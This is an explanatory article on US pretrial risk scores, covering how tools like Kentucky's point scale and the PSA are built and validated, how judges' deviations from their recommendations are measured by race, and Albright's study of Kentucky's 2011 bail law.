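# How judges' deviations from pretrial risk predictions vary by race and by charge

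## What does a judge decide before trial, and what does a risk score add?

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the accused person goes home or waits in jail for the case to end. Waiting in jail is called pretrial detention, and the people held have not been convicted of the charge. In many courts the judge sees a risk score before deciding. A risk score is a number or level, computed from recorded facts about the person and the case, that predicts pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The score often comes with a recommendation, such as releasing the person without bail. Judges can decide otherwise and often do, and researchers have found that they do so at different rates for Black and white defendants and for different charges.

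Pretrial detainees make up about two-thirds of the people in American jails, according to research cited in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). Detention before trial makes a conviction more likely and tends to go with longer sentences. It can also upend a family's life while the law still presumes the detainee innocent.

### From booking to the decision

When police in Kentucky arrested someone in 2012, a pretrial services officer, who worked for the courts, interviewed the person after booking and calculated a risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer phoned a judge, described the person and the alleged incident, and gave the risk level. The judge then decided in a few minutes, without the defendant on the line and before any prosecutor had looked at the case, because Kentucky police file charges themselves. Albright listened to eight sample calls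 and heard the same few items in them: name, age, risk information, the list of charges, and an account of the incident from the police report. If the person had not paid any bail within a day of the decision, the officer told the court, and the judge could change the terms.

Kentucky uses the phone because its people live far apart. Most places hold a hearing, called the first appearance, where the judge may learn more. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied these hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The judge there had a police officer's sworn statement about the arrest. The defense attorney sometimes added how long the person had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes added details of the incident or the criminal record. Hearings are still quick. DeMichele, Comfort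 and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities for *The Intuitive-Override Model* and note that a judge may make dozens of these decisions in one session.

The mildest option is release on recognizance (called a signature bond in Wisconsin), in which the person promises to return to court and owes nothing. A judge can also release the person under supervision, with conditions such as electronic monitoring or regular drug tests. Another option is money bail, a set sum that someone must pay or secure before the person is released. The judge can also order detention outright.

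Money bail often leads to detention because many people cannot pay it. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* reports that people who could not afford their bail had an average income of $11,000 to $16,000 a year. Albright therefore groups money bail with detention as "harsh" bail and calls every release without a payment "lenient." In the 1,891 Dane County cases that Imai and colleagues analyzed, about three quarters of defendants got a signature bond, 14 percent had to deposit up to $1,000 in cash, and 12 percent had to deposit more.

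US law favors release before trial. The Supreme Court has called pretrial detention a "carefully limited exception," and under the American Bar Association's standards a judge should set the lowest bail that will secure the person's return to court and the safety of the public. States differ on how much public safety counts. Imai and colleagues cite a provision of Arizona's constitution and an Iowa statute under which judges weigh the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, along with other factors. New York's statute, when they wrote, covered only the risk of a missed court date. A prediction of new arrests therefore has a clear legal use in Arizona that it did not have in New York.

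### How a risk score is built

The designers of a risk tool start with records of past cases in which the defendant was released before trial. They fit a statistical model to estimate how strongly each recorded fact was associated with missed court dates and new arrests. Then they usually convert the results into whole-number points that a court employee can add up.

Most risk assessment tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*. The only advanced machine learning tool they found in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. One likely reason is that the tools use only a few simple inputs (age, criminal record, pending charges), so there are few complex patterns for machine learning to detect. In simulations, machine learning has outperformed the older methods only some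 of the time.

The Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a set of twelve yes-or-no questions that the state used until mid-2013, is a good example because every part of it is visible. The table gives the points in force from March 2011, as listed in an earlier draft of the same paper, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024).

| Fact about the person or case | Points |
|---|---|
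| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past twelve months | 2 |
| Active warrant for a missed court date, or an earlier missed date in a felony or misdemeanor case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
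| Earlier missed date in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |
| **Highest possible total** | **24** |

Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A defendant with a steady job and address, one old misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date would score 4, which is low. Another pending case would raise the total to 11, which is moderate. A history of drug abuse would bring it to 13, still moderate, and an old felony conviction as well would bring it to 14, which is high. The officer phoned the judge with the level but not the points, so the judge heard the same level for a 6 as for a 13, but a higher one for a 14.

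The points reflect how well each fact predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not how serious the alleged crime is. A pending case adds 7 points, while a current charge in one of the three listed felony classes adds only 1, and a serious charge may not predict either outcome very well. A judge could therefore hear in the same call that a defendant was low risk and faced a very serious charge, and had to decide how to weigh the two.

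In July 2013 Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases in some 300 jurisdictions. Arizona, New Jersey and Utah also use it statewide, as do many counties and cities elsewhere. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the organization that helps courts adopt the tool, lists its nine factors:

- age at arrest
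- whether the current offense is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- earlier misdemeanor convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

Different subsets of these factors produce a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. The current charge affects only the flag, so two people with the same age and record get the same two scores even if one is accused of shoplifting and the other of armed robbery.

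The risk score counts a defendant's criminal record but not race, gender, jobs or housing. Criminal records differ by race. In Albright's Kentucky data, 42 percent of Black defendants had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 27 percent of white defendants. One judge whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed worried about this, because heavy policing of some communities helps produce the records that the tool counts.

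### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of a risk score's accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to miss court (or face a new arrest) had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that AUC values in that review ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

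Newer figures look similar. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico court districts. The AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates, 0.678 for new criminal activity and 0.584 for new violent crime. By the convention they apply, 0.64 to 0.70 is fair and above 0.71 is good. The violence figure is poor, partly because new violent crime is rare. Of the people the tool flagged for violence, 87 percent had no new violent offense on record.

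Validation studies can only use people who were out of jail, because people in jail have little chance to miss court or be arrested again. It is also less certain that the tools work equally well for every racial group. Desmarais and colleagues found broadly similar accuracy where they could compare groups, but in three comparisons it was notably lower for defendants of color than for white defendants, though still fair to good. Severson and colleagues could not compare groups because race and ethnicity were missing for 65 percent of their sample.

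### From prediction to recommendation to decision

A prediction concerns what a person is likely to do, and a recommendation concerns what the judge should do about it. The word "algorithm" tends to cover both, but with the PSA, local officials write the rule that turns a prediction into a recommendation. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* says the tool itself does not recommend release or detention. Each jurisdiction draws up its own Release Conditions Matrix, which matches scores to conditions of release. As Severson and colleagues point out, identical scores can therefore lead to different recommended conditions in different places. The rules also change over time. When DeMichele and colleagues did their interviews, the PSA guidelines still provided for a recommendation to detain, which the newer matrix has dropped.

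The key choice is the cut-off, the score at which the recommendation changes. In New Mexico, 90 percent of defendants with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared as required. For the next five scores, the rates were 83, 73, 63, 50 and 48.5 percent. These rates don't establish the point at which release becomes unwise. An official who would accept at most a one-in-four chance of a missed date would draw the line after score 2. Another, who thinks a missed date rarely justifies jail, might recommend release at all six scores. A stricter cut-off recommends against release for more people who would have come to court, while a looser one recommends release for more people who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice "normative rather than an empirical matter."

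Kentucky's cut-off was a policy choice. Judges there could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a new state law added advice against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. About 90 percent of cases scored below the cut-off of 14 points, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. Lawmakers chose 14 because they wanted fewer people in jail, and they could have chosen 2 with the same tool and predictions.

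The judge decides last and may depart from the recommendation. This is a deviation, which many papers call an override. In a harsh deviation, the judge detains someone recommended for release, or sets bail or other conditions. In a lenient deviation, the judge releases someone the rule marked for detention, or grants unconditional release where the rule called for something stricter. How the rule is written determines which deviations are possible. Kentucky's 2011 law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so judges there could deviate only in the harsh direction.

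A judge who deviates from a risk score isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the judge may have read a victim's statement or know about a mental illness, and the score includes neither. The judges whom DeMichele and colleagues interviewed tended to describe the PSA as "one tool among many," and they gave reasons for being both stricter and more lenient than it recommended. Some looked for more information in domestic violence cases and would consider overriding the recommendation if the victim was afraid of the defendant. Another thought it counterproductive that the rule does not favor releasing people repeatedly charged with public nuisance offenses, whom the tool rates very high risk because they miss so many hearings.

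## How are deviations measured, and what can a racial difference in them show?

Researchers measure deviations by comparing each judge's decision with the recommendation in the same case. The basic measure is the "following rate," the share of cases with a given recommendation in which the judge follows it. If 100 defendants have a release recommendation and judges release 70 of them, the following rate is 70 percent and the rate of harsh deviation is 30 percent. Researchers can then compare the rates for Black and white defendants, but the meaning of a difference depends on which defendants they include.

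### What counts as a deviation

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 release decisions from 2021 to 2023. New York City's tool scores people from 0 to 25, and a higher score means the person is more likely to attend every court date, the reverse of the Kentucky scale. It yields one of three recommendations:

- release on recognizance, which only that decision matches
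- "not recommended" for release on recognizance, which a judge matches by ordering supervised release, money bail or detention
- "consider all options," from which no decision can deviate, so Goh and colleagues compute no following rate for it

The definition of a match affects the results considerably. Among people charged with violent felonies and recommended for release on recognizance, judges granted it in 30 percent of cases, ordered supervised release in 29 percent, and ordered money bail or detention in 41 percent. The rate of harsh deviation is therefore 70 percent if supervised release counts as a deviation, and 41 percent if it doesn't. The lower figure is more relevant to jail populations, but it still overstates detention because some people pay their bail and go home.

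A decision that matches the recommendation doesn't prove that the judge relied on it or even read it. Judges consider many of the same facts that the tool uses, such as missed court dates, and can reach the same answer on their own. A judge who deviates may not have read the recommendation either. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether judges had read or relied on the recommendations, and they suggest observing hearings or surveying judges to find out.

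Before Kentucky's 2011 law, about a third of judges' decisions on low- and moderate-risk defendants already matched what the law would later recommend. The share of decisions that match the recommendation after the law therefore includes some that judges would have made anyway.

Kentucky's records don't show what officers and judges discussed on the phone, but Albright estimated indirectly how often judges heard the risk label. People just above and just below the cutoff between low and moderate risk got the same recommendation, so only the label differed. A "low" label instead of a "moderate" one raised the rate of release without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law required judges to consider the risk level, and by 9.9 points afterward. If judges always heard the label after the law, and reacted to it equally strongly in both periods, they heard it in about 80 percent of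 the earlier cases (7.9 divided by 9.9).

### Defendants with the same recommendation

The simplest racial comparison takes defendants with the same recommendation, such as release, and computes how often judges follow it for each race. This can show whether the same recommendation leads to the same decision for Black and white defendants, but not whether judges treat similar people differently, because people with the same recommendation can have quite different risk scores.

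In New York City, everyone who scores from 19 to 25 gets a recommendation for release on recognizance, whatever the charge. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for 71 percent of people who scored 25, 54 percent of those who scored 23 or 24, 42 percent of those who scored 21 or 22, and 37 percent of those who scored 19 or 20.

Now suppose that 60 percent of white defendants with this recommendation scored 25 and 40 percent scored 19 or 20, and that the shares were reversed for Black defendants. (These shares are invented.) If judges followed the recommendation for 71 percent of defendants who scored 25 and 37 percent of those who scored 19 or 20, regardless of race, they would follow it for about 57 percent of white defendants and 51 percent of Black defendants, a difference of nearly 7 points before rounding. This difference could arise even if the tool recommended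 release for equal shares of both groups, because their scores above the cut-off could still differ.

A judge can produce a racial difference in harsh deviations just by being stricter than the people who designed the rule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, distinguish two reasons for deviating. A judge may accept the tool's ranking of defendants but want to release fewer of them, or may disagree with the ranking and think that a person with a good score is a poor risk. The first kind of judge in effect has a stricter cut-off than the official one, and everyone who falls between the two gets a harsh deviation. If more Black defendants than white defendants fall in that range, Black defendants get more harsh deviations even though the judge applies the same cut-off to everyone.

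### Defendants with the same score

Comparing people with the same score removes this problem, but it can be difficult because courts may not keep the score. Kentucky's data contained only the risk level, so Albright recalculated each person's score from the recorded facts and the published weights.

If judges treat Black and white defendants with identical scores differently, the score can't be the reason. One defendant may face a more serious charge, which many scores give little or no weight. The prosecutor may have asked for bail in only one of the cases, or the defendants may have come before different judges. In New York City, judges followed recommendations for release on recognizance in 72 percent of nonviolent felony cases in the Bronx, but in 39 to 43 percent in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. If one racial group is more likely to face a strict court, a citywide difference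 can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

Researchers usually add statistical controls, comparing people with the same charge, borough, age group and criminal record. However, controls can remove too much of the racial difference. Suppose judges detain people because of old convictions that have little bearing on whether they will return to court, and Black defendants are more likely to have such convictions. The racial difference would disappear among people with the same record, even though judges would still be jailing Black defendants more often for a poor reason.

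*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) explains its approach with a well-known American employment case. The Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees. In 1971 the Supreme Court found the rule unlawful because a diploma had little to do with doing the job well, even though the company applied the rule equally to everyone. A study that compared only employees with diplomas would have missed the rule's effect on Black employees.

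Arnold and colleagues call this error included variables bias. It can cause a comparison with many controls to understate the unjustified part of a racial difference in release rates. A raw comparison can exaggerate that part through the opposite error, omitted variables bias, which occurs when a study fails to account for a real difference in risk between the groups.

### Defendants with the same misconduct potential

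To avoid both errors, Arnold and colleagues compare Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, that is, whether they would commit pretrial misconduct if released. They chose this standard because bail decisions are meant to release most people while limiting pretrial misconduct. Defendants who would come to court and stay out of trouble have the same claim to release. If judges release the white defendants in this group more often than the Black defendants, the difference is unwarranted, whether it comes from race itself or from something associated with race, such as an old conviction.

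This comparison doesn't reveal a judge's motives, and its results depend on how the authorities record misconduct. A new arrest reflects police activity as well as the person's conduct. Arnold and colleagues note that heavier policing of Black neighborhoods could produce racial differences in measured risk. They take such earlier differences as given and measure only what the release decision adds.

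The same standard can be applied to the recommendations themselves. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* reports estimates from New York City for a machine learning algorithm whose training data left out race and ethnicity. The algorithm still recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference made up 77 percent of the total racial difference in its recommendations. A simpler model, resembling a widely used pretrial tool, gave similar results. A judge who followed all of these recommendations would show no racial difference in deviations but would still treat Black and white defendants unequally by this standard.

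### The outcomes that nobody sees

Misconduct potential is the fairest basis for comparison, but it's also the hardest to observe. Court records show whether a released person came back to court. They can't show what a detained person would have done, and researchers call this the missing-outcome problem. It affects the two kinds of deviation differently:

| Recommendation | Judge releases | Judge detains |
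|---|---|---|
| Release | Match, outcome known | Harsh deviation, outcome unknown |
| Detain | Lenient deviation, outcome known | Match, outcome unknown |

Anyone can later check how a judge's decision to release someone against the recommendation turned out, but nobody can check this for a decision to detain someone against it. Albright points out that this also affects judges' incentives, because the public can blame a judge for releasing someone who is then arrested again but never learns that a detained person would have done nothing wrong.

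Suppose judges release 80 of 100 people with a release recommendation, and 8 of those 80 miss a court date. The records don't show how many of the 20 detained people would have missed one if released. The rate for all 100 could therefore be anywhere from 8 percent, if none of the 20 would have, to 28 percent, if all of them would have.

Detained people might, if released, have behaved differently from the people judges did release, because judges may detain people for reasons that are not in the data, such as a threat the victim described. Detained people are riskier than released people with the same score if judges choose well, but may not be if judges choose badly. The quality of judges' choices may also differ by race, so the missing outcomes for detained people can distort a comparison between Black and white defendants in either direction.

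### How near-random assignment of judges helps

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see very similar groups of defendants, with about the same share who would miss court if released. Researchers can use the difference in these judges' release rates to learn about the defendants strict judges detain.

Arnold and colleagues explain the idea with an imaginary "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. Almost no outcomes are missing for this judge, so the misconduct rate among the people released is close to the average for all defendants, including those other judges would have detained. Real courts have no such judge, so the researchers extend the pattern among the most lenient judges to the point where everyone is released. They do this separately for Black and white defendants to estimate the average misconduct rate for each race.

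Those two averages are enough to fill the hole in the records. The table shows how, with invented numbers for a single judge.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 84 | 71 |
| Released, and committed misconduct | 12 | 15 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released (estimated) | 20 | 30 |
| Release rate among people who would commit misconduct | 12 of 20, or 60% | 15 of 30, or 50% |
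| Release rate among people who would not | 72 of 80, or 90% | 56 of 70, or 80% |

The first three rows come from court records. Near-random assignment makes it possible to estimate the fourth, and the last two follow by arithmetic. This judge releases white defendants 13 percentage points more often than Black defendants overall. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the difference is 10 points. The other 3 points come from the difference in average misconduct potential between the two groups.

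When Arnold and colleagues did this with real New York City data, they found an overall difference of 6.8 points between Black and white defendants' release rates. By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of it remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential. Also holding criminal history and type of crime constant reduced this unwarranted difference by 0.7 points, which a study with the usual controls would have missed.

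The method works only where the assignment of judges is close to random, where some judges release most of the people they see, and where judges' legal goal is the one the researchers assume. Arnold and colleagues used it to study release decisions in general, rather than deviations from a recommendation. Angelova and colleagues used it to test whether judges' deviations are more accurate than the recommendations.

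### From deviations to the racial gap in detention

Even a perfect measurement of one kind of deviation doesn't show what deviations do to the racial gap in detention, the difference in percentage points between the shares of Black and white defendants whom judges detain. For that, we need to put both kinds of deviation together. Suppose every defendant has a recommendation either to release or to detain, and every decision is one or the other. A group's detention rate is then

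**p(1 − l) + (1 − p)h**

where *p* is the share of the group with a detain recommendation, *l* is the rate of lenient deviation, and *h* is the rate of harsh deviation. The first part of the formula counts people whom judges detain in line with the recommendation. The second part counts people whom judges detain against it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let 25 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants have a detain recommendation. Judges are also harsher toward Black defendants with a release recommendation, and detain 15 percent of them, compared with 10 percent of white defendants. If judges release half of the people with a detain recommendation, whatever their race, the detention rates are

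- Black defendants: 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15 = 23.75 percent
- white defendants: 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 16 percent

The gap is 7.75 points. The next table compares it with the gap if judges followed every recommendation, and with the gap if they released only 20 percent of the people recommended for detention.

| | Black | White | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges follow every recommendation | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
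| Harsh deviations of 15% and 10%, lenient deviations of 50% | 23.75% | 16% | 7.75 points |
| Harsh deviations of 15% and 10%, lenient deviations of 20% | 31.25% | 20.5% | 10.75 points |

Judges are equally harsh toward Black defendants in the last two rows, but in one row the racial gap is narrower than the recommendations alone would produce, and in the other it is wider.

Lenient deviations lower the detention rate more for the group with more detain recommendations. The harsh deviations add 11.25 points to the Black detention rate and 8.5 points to the white rate, which widens the gap by 2.75 points. If judges release half of the people with a detain recommendation, the Black rate falls by 12.5 points and the white rate by 7.5, which narrows the gap by 5 points. If they release 20 percent, the gap narrows by 2 points. The two effects cancel out when judges release 27.5 percent.

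Equal deviation rates can also change the gap. If judges detained 10 percent of the defendants with a release recommendation in each group, the gap would shrink by 1 point, because a smaller share of Black defendants have that recommendation. Lenient deviations may differ by race too. If judges released 30 percent of Black defendants and 50 percent of white defendants with a detain recommendation, and still detained 15 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants with a release recommendation, the gap would grow to 12.75 points.

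Real systems are more complicated than the formula. New York City has its middle category, Kentucky had no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and money bail detains some people but not others. The example also compares judges' decisions with full obedience to the tool, not with what judges would do without it. Still, a racial difference in harsh deviations is not enough to show whether deviations widen or narrow the gap in detention. That also depends on how often judges release people with a detain recommendation and how many people of each race receive one.

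## What happened in Kentucky when judges were advised to release most defendants?

In 2011, House Bill 463 advised Kentucky judges against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already hear the risk levels before the law, so researchers can separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. After the law took effect, judges released more Black defendants and more white defendants without money bail, but the increase was nearly twice as large for white defendants. This opened a racial gap that had barely existed before.

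### What House Bill 463 changed

Legislators passed the law after Kentucky's incarcerated population grew significantly between 2000 and 2010. The law is about 150 pages long and took effect on June 8, 2011, but it changed only two things about the phone call between the pretrial officer and the judge. The officer now had to report the risk level, whereas reporting it had been optional, and the judge now had a recommendation to consider. Officers still calculated the score the same way as before.

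A judge who wanted to set money bail anyway had to give a reason, but a couple of words to the officer, such as "flight risk," were enough. The Intercept (2020) reported that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Ninety percent of cases fell below the cut-off, but only 32 percent ended in release without money bail. To follow the legislators' advice in full, judges would have had to decide at least 58 of every 100 cases differently.

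Getting out of jail on money bail is also harder in Kentucky than in most states. Elsewhere, people who can't afford their bail can often pay a bondsman a fee to put up the money, but Kentucky banned commercial bail bonds in 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man couldn't pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

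### How Albright isolated the effect of the recommendation

Simply comparing bail decisions before and after June 2011 could be misleading. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, so people jailed after it took effect may have faced more serious charges. Albright dropped these offenses from the data and kept only the first bail decision in each case. She also limited the data to decisions between March 18, 2011, when Kentucky last changed the points in its risk score, and the end of June 2013, when it replaced the tool.

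She then used high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The law gave judges no advice about them, so anything else that made judges more lenient in mid-2011 should have affected their cases too. She estimated the effect of the recommendation as the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants minus the change for high-risk defendants, a method called difference-in-differences.

The rate of release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 percent to about 47 percent, and hardly changed for high-risk defendants. This suggests that judges followed the recommendation in a little under half of low- and moderate-risk cases. Although the law had a large effect, judges still deviated harshly more often than they followed the recommendation.

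The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by 14.8 points from 60 percent among people who scored 0, and by 10.1 points from 18 percent among people who scored 13. The second rise is smaller in points but much larger relative to its starting rate.

Albright's other method compares people just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants who scored 13 were about as risky as those who scored 14, but only those who scored 13 had the recommendation. After the law, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation wasn't the only reason, because judges were also told "moderate" instead of "high," and about 40 percent of people just below the cut-off had an earlier felony conviction, compared with 60 percent just above it.

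Those other differences also existed before the law, when there was no recommendation, and produced a jump of 6.5 points at the same place. Subtracting this from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Judges granted release without money bail to 16 percent of people who scored 14, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 percent.

The risk label may account for a little of the 6.2 points, because judges apparently did not hear the risk level in about a fifth of cases before the law. Albright calculates that hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could have had an effect of at most 8.1 points at this cut-off. A fifth of that is 1.6 points, so the recommendation accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30 to 40 percent. Her March 2024 draft gave a higher estimate of 7.6 points, or almost 50 percent, which McKay reports.

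The weakest part of the design is the short period before the law. Kentucky changed its scoring in March 2011, so Albright has less than three months of decisions from before the law to compare with two years of decisions from after it. The estimates for the earlier period are therefore much less precise.

### The increase was smaller for Black defendants

The results by race come from Albright's March 2024 draft. The April 2025 version has no analysis by race, so these numbers haven't gone through the revisions that lowered the overall estimate near the cut-off.

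The draft covers 119,427 cases with white defendants and 22,662 with Black defendants. Black people made up 16 percent of defendants, in a state whose population was about 8 percent Black in 2010. Albright ran the difference-in-differences comparison separately for each race:

| Release without money bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% | 1.4 points |
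| Estimated effect of the recommendation | +17.5 points | +9.4 points | |
| Earlier rate plus the effect | 48.7% | 39.2% | 9.5 points |

The last row is simple addition, but it is close to what Albright found in the raw data. Among defendants with the recommendation, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail. Black defendants were clearly better off than before the law, but further behind white defendants.

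Albright's direct estimate of the difference between the two effects is 8.0 points. It is statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from about 1 point to about 15. The recommendation almost certainly helped white defendants more, but how much more is much less certain.

Differences in risk scores can't explain this. Black defendants did have higher scores on average (6.4, compared with 5.3 for white defendants), mainly because more of them had records of missed court dates, felony convictions or convictions for violence, so Albright compared people with identical scores. Before the law, the rates for Black and white defendants often overlapped, and at a few scores Black defendants did better. After the law, white defendants did better at every score that qualified for the recommendation. Above the cut-off, where judges had no recommendation, there was no consistent gap in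 either period.

If judges had followed every recommendation and set money bail for everyone else, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get release without money bail, because somewhat more of them scored at or above the cut-off of 14. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. Full compliance would still have widened the gap slightly from its level before the law, but it would have raised the rate of release without money bail from about a third to about nine in ten for both groups.

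These figures describe bail decisions, not detention. The racial gap in detention could be larger or smaller than the gap in bail if Black and white defendants differ in how often they can pay. The detention-rate formula in the previous section requires the share of people who stay in jail, which Albright's race results do not include.

### Most of the gap came from differences between judges

One explanation for the gap is that individual judges followed the recommendation for their white defendants and deviated from it for their Black ones. The defendant wasn't on the phone, but judges could have inferred race from a name or learned it from the case forms they received, which listed race at the time.

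Another explanation is that the judges who changed their habits least happened to see the most Black defendants. This is quite plausible in Kentucky, because each judge works in a particular part of the state and the share of defendants who are Black varies widely by county. That share is below 5 percent in more than half of the counties and above 30 percent in a handful.

In this example with invented numbers, two judges each see 100 defendants who qualify for release, and neither treats Black and white defendants differently.

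| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 95 | 60 |
| Black defendants | 5 | 40 |
| Release without money bail before the law | 30% | 30% |
| Release without money bail after the law | 50% | 35% |

Before the law, 30 percent of defendants of each race are released without money bail. Afterward, 44 percent of white defendants are released this way but only 37 percent of Black defendants, because most of the Black defendants appear before Judge B. The statewide gap is now more than 7 points, even though neither judge treats anyone differently by race.

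To find out which explanation fits better, Albright allowed each judge's response to the law to differ and compared Black and white defendants who came before the same judge. The racial gap in the recommendation's effect fell from 8.0 points to 1.7, or to 2.4 when she did the same by county. About three quarters of the gap therefore came from differences between judges or between counties.

The remaining 1.7 points is not statistically significant, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from about 9 points in white defendants' favor to about 5 points in Black defendants' favor. Many Kentucky judges see hardly any Black defendants, so there is little evidence of how those judges would treat them. Albright's result is good evidence that differences between judges mattered a great deal, but weak evidence that individual judges treated Black and white defendants alike.

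She also measured the pattern directly, using the 114 judges who had made at least 50 bail decisions both before and after the law. They were about a quarter of the state's judges but decided 97.5 percent of the cases. A judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher than another's typically had a response to the recommendation that was 4.1 points smaller, which is a big difference given that the average response was about 15 points. Other methods of calculation gave differences of 4.1 to 6.2 points.

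### Do recommendations protect judges from blame?

Albright first addresses why judges responded to the recommendation at all. Most of them already had the risk levels, so if they used the recommendation only to learn how risky a defendant was, the law should have changed very little.

Albright proposes that the recommendation made mistakes less risky for judges. The public can blame a judge for a release that goes wrong but rarely for a needless detention, so a judge who worries about blame has a reason to set money bail. With the recommendation in place, the judge can point to the law if something goes wrong. In an interview with McKay, Albright said that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature."

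Her model puts this in a formula. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant commits misconduct after release without money bail, and let *M* be the cost to the judge, in criticism or lost votes, if that happens. Let *d* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost that the judge attaches to jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

**m × M > d × D**

For illustration, suppose that half of the people with money bail stay in jail, that *D* is 2 and that *M* is 10. The right-hand side is then 1, so the judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 10 percent chance of misconduct. If the recommendation cuts *M* to 5, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and everyone between 10 and 20 percent now goes home without paying, even though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

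To test this, Albright looked at defendants with a misdemeanor charge and a risk score of 0. Judges would have learned nothing new from the label "low risk" because these defendants had no convictions, missed court dates or pending cases. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, so judges were evidently responding to the advice itself.

It's harder to show that judges were responding because of blame. Albright has no data on criticism of judges and relies on examples from elsewhere. Reporters in New York City heard judges say that they were releasing people only because the law required it. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man given low bail killed six people, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. That case suggests that a recommendation can also increase the blame for a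 lenient deviation.

Other motives would produce the same rise in Kentucky. Some judges may have thought they ought to respect the legislature's wishes, and others may have found it easier to go along than to give a reason for deviating. The April 2025 version of the Albright paper refers to reduced liability, but the abstract on the paper's Minneapolis Fed page attributes the results more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions," which could include any of these motives.

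### Why might the protection be weaker in some places?

Albright attributes the racial gap to the recommendation giving judges less protection from blame in counties with more Black defendants. Kentucky judges are elected, so a judge in such a county might worry that voters would be angry about a crime by a released defendant, whatever the legislature had recommended. In the example above, if *M* fell only from 10 to 8, the threshold would rise only from 10 to 12.5 percent, and far fewer people would benefit.

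She finds some support in work by the economists Benjamin Feigenberg and Conrad Miller (2021), who found that courts in Southern states punished most severely where about 40 percent of defendants were Black, and less severely where nearly all defendants were of one race. In the Kentucky counties with the most Black defendants, the share is close to 40 percent. However, Feigenberg and Miller studied how severe courts were, not how judges responded to advice, so their findings are consistent with the theory but don't test it.

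Counties with many Black defendants also differ from other counties in ways that might matter more. For example, they may be larger and have more experienced judges who are less willing to change their habits. Albright collected information on 94 of the 114 judges and added it to the comparison in stages. The table shows how much smaller a judge's response was for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of defendants who were Black. The last column gives the standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually treat an estimate as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

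| Factors held constant | Reduction in response (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Judge's race, sex and experience | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Also the 2010 elections: contested races and number of voters | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Also rates of rearrest and missed court dates among the judge's earlier defendants | 3.2 | 1.6 |
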